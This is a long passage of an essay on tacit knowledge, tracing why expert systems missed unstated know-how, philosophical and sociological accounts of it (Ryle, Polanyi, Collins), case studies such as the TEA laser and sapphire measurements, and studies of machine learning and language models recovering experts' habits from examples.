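Some know-how stayed out of the rules because the builders didn't think of it as knowledge. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe began fieldwork in American expert system laboratories in 1986 and published two articles about it in 1993. The knowledge engineers she watched tended to treat knowledge as something in an individual expert's head that they could extract and state as rules. They relied heavily on interviews and seldom watched experts at work, where they might have noticed how much the experts depended on colleagues or on knowing whom to ask.

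Forsythe found that knowledge engineers also left much of their work out when they described their own jobs. They said they built systems and wrote programs. Meetings, messages, advising students and keeping the machines running took up much of the day, but they didn't count these as real work. A knowledge engineer who leaves such tasks out of an account of his own job is unlikely to ask a physician about them.

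Clancey came to a similar view of his old team. He wrote in 1993 that they had seen knowledge engineers as "like priests", who received the word from experts and passed it down to everyone else without adding anything. The team assumed that whatever the program's users knew was incomplete and naive. They had not considered that a medical student also needs to learn how the rules relate to the parts of medical practice that nobody has formalized. Clancey wrote that if he could start again, he would give students the program and challenge them to find clinical cases it could not handle, and to explain why.

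Forsythe's fieldwork covered only a few laboratories, and some commercial developers were more alert to these issues. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins thought that a system succeeded only if it did whatever its users needed in order to gain the expertise. They also noticed that managers were sometimes surprised by how a job was actually done.

The sociologist Harry Collins had an unusual chance to compare the two ways of learning a craft. In 1985 Collins, R. H. Green and R. C. Draper described an expert system for growing semiconductor crystals, which they had built at the University of Bath. Draper was the expert crystal grower. Collins helped to put his knowledge into rules, but also learned to grow crystals by working beside him. The rules left out a good deal that Collins picked up in the laboratory. (The next section takes up his explanation of why some know-how resists being written down.)

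A user who already knows the craft can supply what the rules omit, usually without noticing. In his 1990 book *Artificial Experts*, Collins argued that the gaps become an insoluble problem only when people expect non-experts to use the system. Ennals, in *Book Reviews*, remarked that this would be awkward for commercial developers, who often sold expert systems as a way to do without scarce specialists.

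XCON's history fits this argument quite well. Digital's technical editors kept their jobs and used the program for the repetitive orders, which gave them more time for the interesting ones. They could recognize a strange configuration. When users can do that, the program's measured success is partly theirs, and an evaluation that scores only the output won't separate their contribution from the program's.

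### Why most systems fell out of use

Most of the commercial expert systems that Gill (1995) traced in *Early Expert-Systems* had fallen into disuse or been abandoned by 1992, while about a third were still thriving. Gill located an important subset of the applications in a 1987 catalog by telephone and collected detailed information on each. He used this information to test explanations for why expert systems failed, such as that they lacked too much of the know-how they needed.

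The short-lived systems seemed to have been abandoned mainly for managerial reasons, and had not generally failed to meet their technical or economic goals. Users didn't accept the system, the company couldn't keep the developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the organization's priorities changed. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins had already seen some of these problems in Britain, where they blamed weak management commitment, poor organization and secrecy for holding projects back.

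*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* gives a more favorable picture, recording 440 expert systems in use. But it is based on publications, and companies are more likely to write about a new system than about switching one off. A program could easily be listed as a success and be out of use a few years later.

Gill's findings are evidence against the idea that the field failed because of faulty elicitation, but they don't show how much damage it did. A project that collapsed because the expert couldn't explain what he knew would probably never have reached a catalog of commercial applications. The survey therefore mainly shows what happened to systems that had got past the elicitation bottleneck. The bottleneck helps explain why these systems were so narrow and took so long to build, but not why a company would abandon one that worked.

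Some of Gill's managerial causes also involve lost knowledge. When a developer left, the company lost someone who knew why a condition was in a rule and what might go wrong if it were removed. Clancey's group could ask MYCIN's authors, and Digital could afford long apprenticeships. A smaller company whose programmer had left could do neither, so it lost undocumented expertise about the program even if the original specialist had explained everything perfectly. User resistance is harder to interpret. Users may have rejected a program because it ignored things they knew, or because it was slow or threatened their jobs, and these problems would call for different remedies. A change in a company's priorities may have nothing to do with knowledge.

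The market account is about the companies that sold the technology. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, reproduces a 1985 forecast that the artificial intelligence market would grow from $719 million that year to more than $4.2 billion in 1990. Expert systems made up only $810 million of the 1990 figure. Nearly twice as much was expected to come from special computers for running such software, but ordinary machines soon did the same work for less. In Britain, D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that businesses mostly used cheap "shells", inference engines sold without rules, on personal computers.

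Gill noted that the market turned out to be about a tenth of the $4 billion predicted in 1985. Sales figures from the time were also unreliable. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), for example, relied largely on asking vendors about their own business, a method its editor admitted was "less than scientific". Forecasts like the 1985 one help explain why so many investors arrived and then left, and why so many suppliers closed. They are little evidence of whether any particular rule base was good, though a customer whose supplier had closed might have found even a good one hard to maintain.

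Expert systems also remained in use more than the commercial collapse suggests. Some rules survived inside ordinary software, and some companies kept using expert systems openly, as Gaines describes. At the drug company Eli Lilly, one system monitored fermentation tanks and reached the same conclusions as a specialist named Phil, which freed 40 hours of his time each month. The staff called it "Phil in a box". It paged Phil or an assistant whenever it detected a problem or its conclusion was uncertain. Phil took early retirement in 1993, as did many of the plant's other experienced fermentation staff, so some later pages presumably went to people who had seen fewer failed fermentations.

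## Which kinds of know-how resist being written down

Before Phil retired, someone could have sat with him and written down more of what he knew about failed fermentations, though it is less clear that anyone could have captured all of it. Philosophers had been arguing since the 1940s that some know-how can't be put into statements. Their arguments are partly right, but they prove less than people often suppose. Studies of scientists trying to copy one another's work show more clearly what goes missing and why.

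### Ryle's regress

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule, tactic and maxim he can think of. The weak player memorizes them all but may still play badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it.

The strong player could add a rule for choosing between maxims, but the weak player might apply that one stupidly too. Ryle's argument runs roughly as follows:

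1. Suppose that every intelligent act requires a person to consult a rule first.
2. Consulting and applying a rule is itself something people can do intelligently or stupidly.
3. To apply the first rule intelligently, a person must therefore consult a second, and to apply the second he must consult a third, without end.
4. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

The regress shows that people must be able to apply some rules without consulting any others. Hertzberg (2023) argues in *Acting Automatically* that we have to assume at least some skills work without such guidance. But the regress does not show that any particular skill cannot be described. Ryle himself thought it always possible, in principle, to state why a skilled person tends to succeed.

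The regress also doesn't rule out a skilled program made of rules, because an expert system's inference engine is built to apply rules without needing a further rule for how to apply them. But someone still has to judge whether a radiator counts as "cold at the top" before the program can use the plumber's rule, and that judgment takes a skill the rule doesn't contain.

Some philosophers still hold that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out their replies to Ryle. One reply is that people use facts all the time without consulting them. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes without first thinking that this is how to open a door.

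A harder case for these philosophers is a pupil whose swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully says that the pupil could swim that way too. The pupil now knows a fact about how to swim but may still be unable to swim. These philosophers usually answer that the pupil has to know the fact in a special, practical way. On one version of this answer, that requires being able to carry out each part of the stroke. The dispute matters less than it seems to for anyone writing a manual, because both sides accept that the instructor's sentence didn't teach the pupil to swim.

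### Polanyi's faces and bicycles

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, started from the claim that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example was that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but can't say how they do it. Polanyi acknowledged that witnesses could communicate much more than they could put into words by assembling a likeness from a police collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. But they still had to match the pictures to the face they remembered, he argued, and couldn't say how they did that.

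Polanyi's other well-known example was a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers toward that side, and for a given lean the curve has to be sharper at low speed:

curvature ∝ 1 / speed²

A cyclist who starts to tip over stays upright by steering into the fall, and at twice the speed, a curve a quarter as sharp is enough. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and a beginner who learned it would still fall off, but an engineer building a bicycle-riding robot might find it very useful. So a skill can be described correctly even if nobody could learn it by reading the description.

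These examples show that people have skills they can't describe. Someone else might still be able to describe those skills, and a machine might be able to acquire them. Programs, for example, now learn to recognize faces from photographs, without being given a description of how people do it.

Polanyi also made the stronger claim that no knowledge can be wholly explicit, because a reader always needs some unstated knowledge to understand a text. He may well have been right, but the claim applies to a chemistry textbook as much as to cycling, so it doesn't help predict which subjects a language model will be bad at.

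### Collins's three kinds

In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why each stays unsaid.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could say but don't because of how they relate to one another. They may be keeping a secret, or may not realize what the other person needs to hear. One example is the "blue widgets" that a knowledge engineer heard about only by chance. Better questioning can bring out most knowledge of this kind, but the knowledge engineer also has to watch experts who don't notice what they are doing.

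Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Questioning a cyclist reveals little about how to do it. A machine would need sensors for lean and speed, a way to steer, and either practice or a good formula. Collins thought that machines could acquire such skills, since the difficulty of writing them down comes from how human bodies and brains work.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Collins's example was riding a bicycle in traffic, where a cyclist has to judge whether a driver who has caught her eye will wait. The conventions differ from place to place and change over time. Taber, reviewing Collins's book, describes its picture of individuals as parasites feeding on knowledge located in society. On this account, sensors could register the driver's glance, but only someone who had taken part in the local traffic would know what it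 meant.

Collins doubted that machines could acquire collective knowledge at all. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through traffic in several American cities, which counts against the strongest version of that claim, though their developers test them at length in each new city. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) accepts that language models come much closer to human socialization than expert systems did, but denies that learning from the internet is equivalent to it.

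Even algebra depends on shared habits. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, pointed out that a mathematician knows that x means the same in chalk as in print, that a capital X may mean something else, and that x can stand for different numbers in different equations. A complete list of such rules would resemble a list of every past use of x, and it still wouldn't determine how to read a new one.

### The laser that nobody built from the papers

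Collins's 1974 article is mainly about the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defense laboratory first got one running in early 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser. He also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and the literature, but found no others. Several people he spoke to had tried to build the laser using only written sources, including unpublished reports, but none had succeeded. Laboratories learned to build it through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between them. Twice, scientists tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars"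 but had never built a laser himself, and both attempts failed.

Part of the reason was secrecy. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory said that what people publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The British universities saw one another as competitors, and some of their scientists would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing, so the visitor learned only what he or she knew to ask about.

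Even the most open laboratories couldn't pass on everything, because they didn't fully understand their own lasers. One scientist had four contradictory theories of how they worked. The laboratory that had developed one design supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group spent perhaps six months and £2,000 trying to do this and found it impossible. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one built a working laser with lengths of aluminum banister rail as electrodes.

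In this case the written account specified more precision than necessary, and someone who learned only from the equations would have learned to be that precise.

Seven laboratories are a small sample, and Collins admitted that he had chosen a field that suited his argument. The technique was new, and the early articles were mainly meant to establish who had developed it first. A later article gave scale drawings and even manufacturers' part numbers, but the American group that set out to follow it still began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. The study is good evidence that the papers of the time weren't enough, but it doesn't show that no paper could be.

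### Measuring sapphire

Collins later followed a measurement that took about 20 years to get from Moscow to Glasgow. The quality factor of a material, or Q, describes how slowly its vibrations die away. If a crystal vibrates f times a second and takes τ seconds for the vibration to shrink to 37 percent of its original size, then

Q = π × f × τ

Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported Q values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. These crystals vibrate roughly 40,000 times a second, so τ would be about 53 minutes. Western physicists wanted a material like this for the mirrors of gravitational wave detectors, but they couldn't measure a Q above about 5 × 10⁷, for which τ is less than seven minutes. Some of them began to doubt the Russian results.

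In the experiment described in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2000), a physicist hangs a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating with an electric field, and uses a laser to track how the vibration decays. If any energy leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, the measured Q is too low. Most mistakes therefore make the crystal look worse than it is, and the physicist can't easily tell a bad crystal from a bad setup.

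In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Chekhov, worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group spent three more weeks trying 20 different suspensions on a crystal Chekhov had left behind, until he checked his notebooks and told them that the crystal was not as good as he had said. They believed him because they had seen how carefully he worked. In June 1999, after another week with him, they measured a Q above 10⁸. A member of the group soon repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

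The Glasgow physicists had learned several things by watching Chekhov. He used a very short thread of fine Chinese silk, where they had used steel piano wire. He greased it with lard, or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Some of the Glasgow physicists had skin that was too dry for this, and they recorded in the laboratory notebook whose grease was on which thread. For trial runs, Chekhov pumped out the air for only half as long as they did, so he could fit in more runs. He also kept making tiny changes for days after they would have accepted a result.

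Most of this can be written down in a paragraph, and some of it was already in print. A book by the Russian group mentioned pork fat and had a diagram of a crystal on a short thread, but a reader could easily assume the diagram was only schematic. The right amount of grease was harder to convey. One physicist could tell whether there was enough from the band it left on the crystal, but could not quantify the amount.

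Collins thought that some of this, such as the length of the thread, had simply gone unmentioned. But he held that words, diagrams and photographs couldn't fully convey how much grease to apply or how much care to take with the clamp, so someone had to demonstrate them. He did not think the Glasgow group had needed to learn anything like a native language, which people speak without knowing how, because both groups already shared a broad "language of science". So one of the best-known cases of tacit knowledge is partly about things people could state once they noticed them, and partly about things Chekhov had to demonstrate. Collins's article has since put the silk and the grease in the written record, where a language model can learn about them.

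He also suggested an easy way to improve scientific papers. Authors could state how hard a result was to get, for instance that it took 17 months and 165 runs. Someone trying to repeat it would then know not to give up after a week. An Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had independently confirmed the Russian values, so learning from the Russians in person, though a great help, may not have been necessary.

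### Nuclear weapons design

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, concluded from the historical record and designers' recollections that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". A country that wanted them again would have to reinvent some of what was lost, even if it had the documents.

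An article in The Independent described how the Manhattan Project's physicists had underestimated the engineering involved. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists hadn't foreseen. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

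The evidence is weaker for nuclear weapons design than for the laser. No nuclear power has forgotten how to design its weapons and then tried to learn again. Designers also have some interest in believing that their judgment is hard to replace, and Los Alamos succeeded without any experienced designers at the start. If this know-how were lost, a capable group could probably recover it, but at considerable cost.

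### Is it only a matter of cost?

Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, offered a "skeptical economist's guide" to the whole subject. They objected that much so-called tacit knowledge is merely not worth the cost of codifying. In its simplest form, the reasoning is that people will write something down if

number of uses × benefit per use > cost of writing + cost of upkeep

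A plumber who works alone gains nothing from a written list of streets with old pipes, but a firm with 20 apprentices might. The night staff's knowledge of which doctors want to be called would take little effort to write down but a lot to keep current. On this view, know-how can stop being tacit because writing it down takes less effort or more people want to read it. *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* explains that the economists' framework allows for knowledge that nobody can articulate. However, much of what people call tacit could be articulated.

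Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, replied that the economists had blurred the difference between facts about the world and skills. They added that a body of knowledge rarely gets written down without losing something, and that writing it down isn't always progress. MYCIN's tetracycline rule is an example of such a loss, since it preserved the instruction without the reason for it. Nightingale (2003), in *If Nelson and Winter are only half right about tacit knowledge*, rejected the division of knowledge into tacit and codified altogether. Another critic, Paul Duguid, returned to Ryle's point that a codebook is useful only to someone who already knows how to read it.

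The economists' account is persuasive for the plumber's streets but fits the sapphire measurement less well. A sentence about the length of the thread would have taken almost no effort to write, and Western researchers would have welcomed it. The papers left it out partly because the Russians didn't know that other people were using long threads, and those people didn't know to ask about length. One could count finding out what to write as a cost, but nobody could have estimated it in advance.

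### The dispute over biology

How much know-how can't easily be written down also affects how much governments should worry about the misuse of published biology. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, examined debates about synthetic biology, a field that aims to make living things easier to engineer. They argued that policymakers focused on materials and published research and neglected the practical skills and organization the work requires, and that this led to exaggerated fears of misuse and misdirected policies.

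They showed quite convincingly that the subject was neglected. None of the influential policy reports they listed used the term "tacit knowledge". A 2011 article by the weapons expert Jonathan Tucker that discussed it at length had five citations when they wrote, while a 2006 article of his that didn't mention it had 96.

On the other side, Gautam Mukunda and colleagues accepted that bioengineering still required a lot of tacit knowledge but expected that to change. They described synthetic biology as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Standard parts and kits can make a skill unnecessary even if nobody puts it into words. Collins had made a similar point about physics, where ready-made "turnkey" equipment is one way a difficult experiment becomes routine. Revill and Jefferson take a middle position. They think information technology has partly eroded some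 kinds of tacit knowledge in biology, but that ignoring the rest still distorts people's view of the threat.

Marris and colleagues show that policy reports left a factor out. They don't show how much that factor matters for a particular task, or how long it will continue to matter that much. Trials that put novices in a laboratory, with and without help from a language model, are a more direct way to find out.

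### What this predicts for a system trained on records

A language model won't necessarily lack all tacit know-how. It may have picked up good judgment from thousands of worked examples in which nobody stated a rule. It may also have read about Chekhov's grease and still be unable to judge how much to use. The predictions below are for a system that learns only from records. Several of them could change if the system had sensors or practiced on tasks with results it could check.

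| Kind of know-how | Why it goes unrecorded | What would capture it | Prediction for a system trained on records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local facts, such as which streets have old pipes | Nobody asked, or writing them down didn't pay | A question to the right person | Lacks them and may answer with what is true of most towns, but is easy to correct |
| Secrets, such as the details that rival laser builders held back | The people who know gain by keeping quiet | A reason to share, or permission | Repeats published accounts that look complete but aren't enough to work from |
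| Details that nobody realized were important, such as the length of Chekhov's thread | The expert doesn't notice them or assumes that everyone does the same | Watching the work and comparing successes with failures | Gives sound general advice that omits a decisive step, or insists on an unnecessary one |
| Amounts and appearances, such as the right band of grease | Ordinary words are too imprecise | Demonstration, or images and measurements linked to results | Names the step but can't tell when someone has done it properly |
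| Bodily skills, such as balancing or feeling a valve about to shear | People do them without words | Sensors, a body of some kind and practice | Describes the skill, perhaps with the correct physics, but can't perform it |
| Judgment in applying rules, as in Ryle's chess example | No list of rules covers its own application | Many worked cases, or practice with feedback | Does well where records contain many worked cases and badly where they contain mostly maxims |
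| Shared and changing conventions, as in traffic or on a hospital ward | They belong to a group, and a written version soon goes out of date | Taking part, or constant updating | Does well on communities that write a lot, and gives generic or outdated answers about those that mostly talk |

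## What machines learn from examples that experts cannot state

The plumber who forgot to mention recently bled radiators still dealt with them correctly. If he filled in a job sheet each time, his sheets contain the rule he left out of the interview. An expert's know-how shapes his decisions even when he can't explain it, and many of those decisions are recorded, for example as a diagnosis in a file or a reply to a customer. A program that learns from enough of these records can sometimes recover know-how that interviews missed.

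### Inducing rules from cases

In rule induction, a program works out rules from cases that experts have already decided. Suppose these are five of the plumber's job sheets:

| Job | Radiator cold at the top | Bled in the last month | What the plumber did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Bled it |
| 2 | Yes | No | Bled it |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Looked for a leak |
| 4 | No | Yes | Adjusted the pump |
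| 5 | No | No | Adjusted the pump |

The program might start with job 3 and look for conditions that are true of it but not of any job the plumber handled differently. "Cold at the top" is also true of jobs 1 and 2, and "bled in the last month" is also true of job 4. Only job 3 meets both conditions, so the program writes a rule to look for a leak when both are true. It then picks a job that no rule covers yet and repeats the search until every job is covered.

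A program could learn from the plumber's job sheets without anyone asking him for his reasons, but the sheets had to record when the system was last bled. Without that information, the first three jobs would look identical, and no program could learn why he treated the third differently.

Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky published the classic comparison of the two methods in 1980. They had one set of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases that came from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they made diagnoses. A program had induced the other set from several hundred plants that pathologists had already diagnosed. Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, give the results for 340 cases:

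| Result | Rules from experts' descriptions | Rules induced from cases |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease somewhere among the suggestions | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of suggestions | 2.9 | 2.6 |

The experts' rules nearly always included the right disease but were much worse at putting it first. The pathologists could evidently say which signs went with which disease. The difficulty was how much each sign should count. The researchers assumed that, for every disease, the essential signs together carried 80 percent of the weight and the confirming signs 20 percent. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the researchers turned the descriptions into rules, rather than from anything the pathologists could not say.

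There are other reasons not to read too much into the 26-point difference. *Classification Accuracy* (Ben-David and Mandel, 1995) notes that the learning program also received background knowledge from experts, so the test did not measure learning from cases alone. At least one of the experts' rules may also have contained a mistake. As published, the rule linked a root rot to low rainfall, but *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992) reports that all ten cases of that disease in a public version of the data had high rainfall. That version differed from the original data, so the mistake is likely but not certain.

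Ben-David and Mandel ran a cleaner test, though with students instead of experts. Fourteen students graded about a hundred imaginary lecturers on a five-point scale, based on scores for qualities such as teaching method and attitude toward students. They then wrote rules to explain their own grades. Grading took most of them less than 20 minutes, while writing the rules took more than an hour. For each student, the researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting numerical weights, on 70 percent of the grades and had it predict the rest. The networks had an average squared error of 0.319, a typical miss of about half a grade. The students' rules had an average squared error of 1.269, a typical miss of a little over one grade. Each of the 14 networks predicted its student's grades better than that student's own rules did.

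These were first drafts, however, and knowledge engineers normally corrected an expert's rules over many test cases. *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models versus "Hand Crafted" Expert Systems* compared learned models with a finished system that an Israeli financial institution used to rate consumer loans. On 390 loans, the expert system chose the right one of ten ratings 43 percent of the time. The best of 36 learned models was right 49 percent of the time, but the difference could be due to chance. Seven models did beat the system when the researchers treated the ratings as numbers and measured how far off each prediction was. Learning from cases clearly works better than using an expert's first draft of the rules, but with only a few hundred cases it may do no better than carefully revised rules.

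### What tutors do and what they say they do

Rule induction needed cases that someone had already reduced to a table. A language model can work from ordinary text and write out what it finds as advice. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this on math tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*.

They used 700 real exchanges between tutors and children in first to fifth grade, each ending with a child's mistake. In one, a novice tutor said that Mike had four cookies and ate three, and the child answered that he had ten left. The tutor called this a good try and awarded a point. The researchers who had assembled the exchanges later asked expert tutors how they would have replied. For this exchange, the expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

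The same researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide. Tutors following it identify the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it, picking from a list at each step. Cho and colleagues used this guide to represent what experts could put into words. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 320 of the exchanges with both the novices' and the experts' replies, and told it to extract the experts' thinking. A typical result had eight steps, such as acknowledging the child's effort, clarifying the concept and encouraging another attempt.

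In the first study, GPT-4o replied to 122 mistakes it had not seen before, using one guide or the other. GPT-4o also scored the replies from 0 to 10 on how useful, caring and human-sounding they were. Replies written with the inferred guide averaged 0.246 points higher than those written with the experts' guide and 0.675 points higher than the experts' own replies.

The second study tested whether the guides helped people. The researchers recruited adults online who had never tutored math and kept 456 after excluding those who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check. Each participant received one of four guides or none, and replied to five mistakes. The researchers compared these replies with the experts' replies to the same mistakes, leaving out the score for sounding human. Novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. The gap was 0.43 points with the experts'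 guide and disappeared with the inferred one. Novices with the inferred guide scored 0.517 points higher than those with the experts' guide.

GPT-4o also wrote the other two guides. It wrote one without seeing any exchanges, and that guide worked about as well as the experts' guide. For the other, it saw the exchanges but had to fit its advice into three steps, and it no longer had a clear advantage over the experts' guide. Both the examples and the format therefore mattered, and the experts might have produced a better guide if their answers had not been compressed into three steps and a set of lists.

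Most of the improvement was in how the replies were phrased. In both studies, the inferred guide led to more caring replies than the experts' guide, but the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The inferred guide told tutors to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60 percent of the novices who used it opened with something like "Good try". In the experts' guide, encouragement was one item in a long list. Any of the four experts could presumably have said that tutors should start with a kind word, but they may have thought it too obvious to mention, as the surgeons did with checking that the equipment works.

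General tips on correcting students, taken from two colleges' web pages, also did about as well overall as the inferred guide, though they led to less useful replies. So a good deal of what the model recovered had already been written down.

The scores are another weakness, because in the main analysis GPT-4o was judging replies to its own advice. When Cho and colleagues checked this, Grok, a model from another company, gave similar results. Repeating the first study with two recent Claude models also gave similar results, but an older, weaker Claude model did not benefit from the guides. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 replies, and their ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). Cho and colleagues did not measure whether any child learned more. The experts also wrote their replies afterward for a dataset, and might have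 written more warmly to a real child who was waiting.

The study covers a single task, in which the expert's behavior consists entirely of text. Within those limits, it is good evidence that a model can find things in experts' work that a careful interview had underemphasized, but weak evidence that the experts were unable to state them.

### Spreading the habits of the best support workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studies learning from examples in a workplace. A large American software company had about 5,000 people, most of them in the Philippines, answering small businesses' technical questions by chat. In 2020 and 2021, the company gave some of them an assistant built on an early GPT model. The supplier had trained the assistant on past chats, labeled by whether the problem was solved, how long it took, and whether the company considered the worker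 a top performer. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies that the worker could use, edit or ignore.

The best workers did things that are hard to put in a manual, such as calming angry customers and asking more questions before settling on a diagnosis. The extra questions took longer at first but kept them from solving the wrong problem. Nobody interviewed them about these habits, because the assistant was trained on the chats themselves.

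Workers with the assistant solved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. The gain was about 30 percent for less skilled and less experienced workers, and people with the assistant and two months on the job did as well as people without it who had more than six months. The most skilled workers gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. One would expect this pattern if the assistant were passing the best workers' habits to everyone else, since the best workers already had those habits.

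Other causes would produce much the same pattern. The assistant also linked to the company's technical documents, which newer workers know less well, and it improved workers' English. The best evidence that habits spread comes from the chats. After the assistant arrived, less skilled workers changed their writing more than skilled workers did, and the two groups' writing became more alike. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence "suggestive".

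Some workers seem to have learned the habits themselves. When the assistant broke down, workers who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before it was introduced, but only if they had usually followed its suggestions. These estimates are rough because outages were rare.

The assistant helped most with moderately unusual problems, shortening those chats by 14 percent. The reduction was about 10 percent for the most common problems, which workers already knew how to handle, and 11 percent for the rarest. When there were too few past chats to draw on, the assistant offered no suggestion. The best workers followed the suggestions more often over time, even though their chats got slightly worse. If they stop working out their own answers, later versions of the assistant will have fewer good examples to learn from.

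### Does text hold only explicit knowledge?

A model trained on text can learn things that the people who wrote the text could not explain. Most people who write English could not state its rules of grammar, but they follow them, and models that learned from their writing produce grammatical English. Tact is similar. A model asked to write an email refusing someone a raise will probably produce something polite and regretful, although no programmer has defined a suitable tone.

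One could reply that the model is only imitating sentences and has nothing that deserves to be called knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, answers with an account of tacit knowledge that the philosopher Martin Davies proposed in 1990. Davies wanted a middle ground between a rule that someone has written into a program, as in an expert system, and behavior that merely happens to fit a rule. He set three conditions for a network to have tacit knowledge:

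1. Its inputs and outputs have meanings (semantic description).
2. Inputs that belong together in meaning pass through the same internal mechanism on the way to an output (causal systematicity).
3. Those inputs share some property that brings this mechanism into play (syntactic structure).

Two networks could correctly complete every sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is, one by memorizing each sentence separately and the other by using a single mechanism for all of them. They would behave identically until someone altered them internally. Altering one memorized sentence would change only that answer, but altering the shared mechanism would change every answer about the tower.

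Davies himself thought networks of this type would fail the third condition. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs have no identical part to trigger the same mechanism. Budding argues that the condition doesn't require an identical part. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists, which can be enough to trigger the same mechanism.

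For the second condition, Budding relies mainly on an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's parameters so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave the new location when they rephrased the question, and most of its answers on other subjects stayed the same. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits didn't carry over to other wordings, and some changed unrelated answers. Another team found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the first team may not have found where the model stores a fact. The experiment also used an early model, GPT-J.

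The argument is a reasonable answer to the charge of mere imitation. But Davies used "tacit" to describe how a system holds knowledge, while Polanyi used it for knowledge that a person cannot put into words. Guidebooks give the location of the Eiffel Tower, but a model could still hold that fact tacitly in Davies's sense without having any know-how that people struggle to express.

Grammar, tact and the support workers' habits are better evidence that text contains more than its writers could explain. In each case, the know-how affected which words people wrote, so a model could learn it from the text. The right amount of grease for a sapphire experiment did not affect the wording of the Russian papers, so a model could not work it out even by reading all of them.

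### Practice against a check

A machine can sometimes learn a skill without any record of people using it. In the simulated sugar factory that psychologists used to study skill, a program could try workforce sizes at random, measure the sugar output, and favor the choices that brought it closer to the target. After enough rounds it would run the factory well, even if no human manager had ever done so. It could also run the factory badly without doing any harm, so it would learn about the situations that good managers avoided and couldn't answer questions about.

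In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and played against itself until it was far better than any person. DeepMind gave it none of the maxims that Ryle's strong player might have recited.

Language models practice in a similar way during post-training, on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check. A program such as Lean can check proofs, and it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it.

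In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, grows exponentially with their size. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation had a proof checked in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also reported, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), that one of its models had found the core of a faster method with no human input.

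No knowledge engineer could have obtained these arguments by interviewing experts, because no expert was known to have them. The models' ability came from a great deal of published mathematics as well as from practice. But the written record did not contain the answer, and a reliable check let people verify it without having to trust the models.

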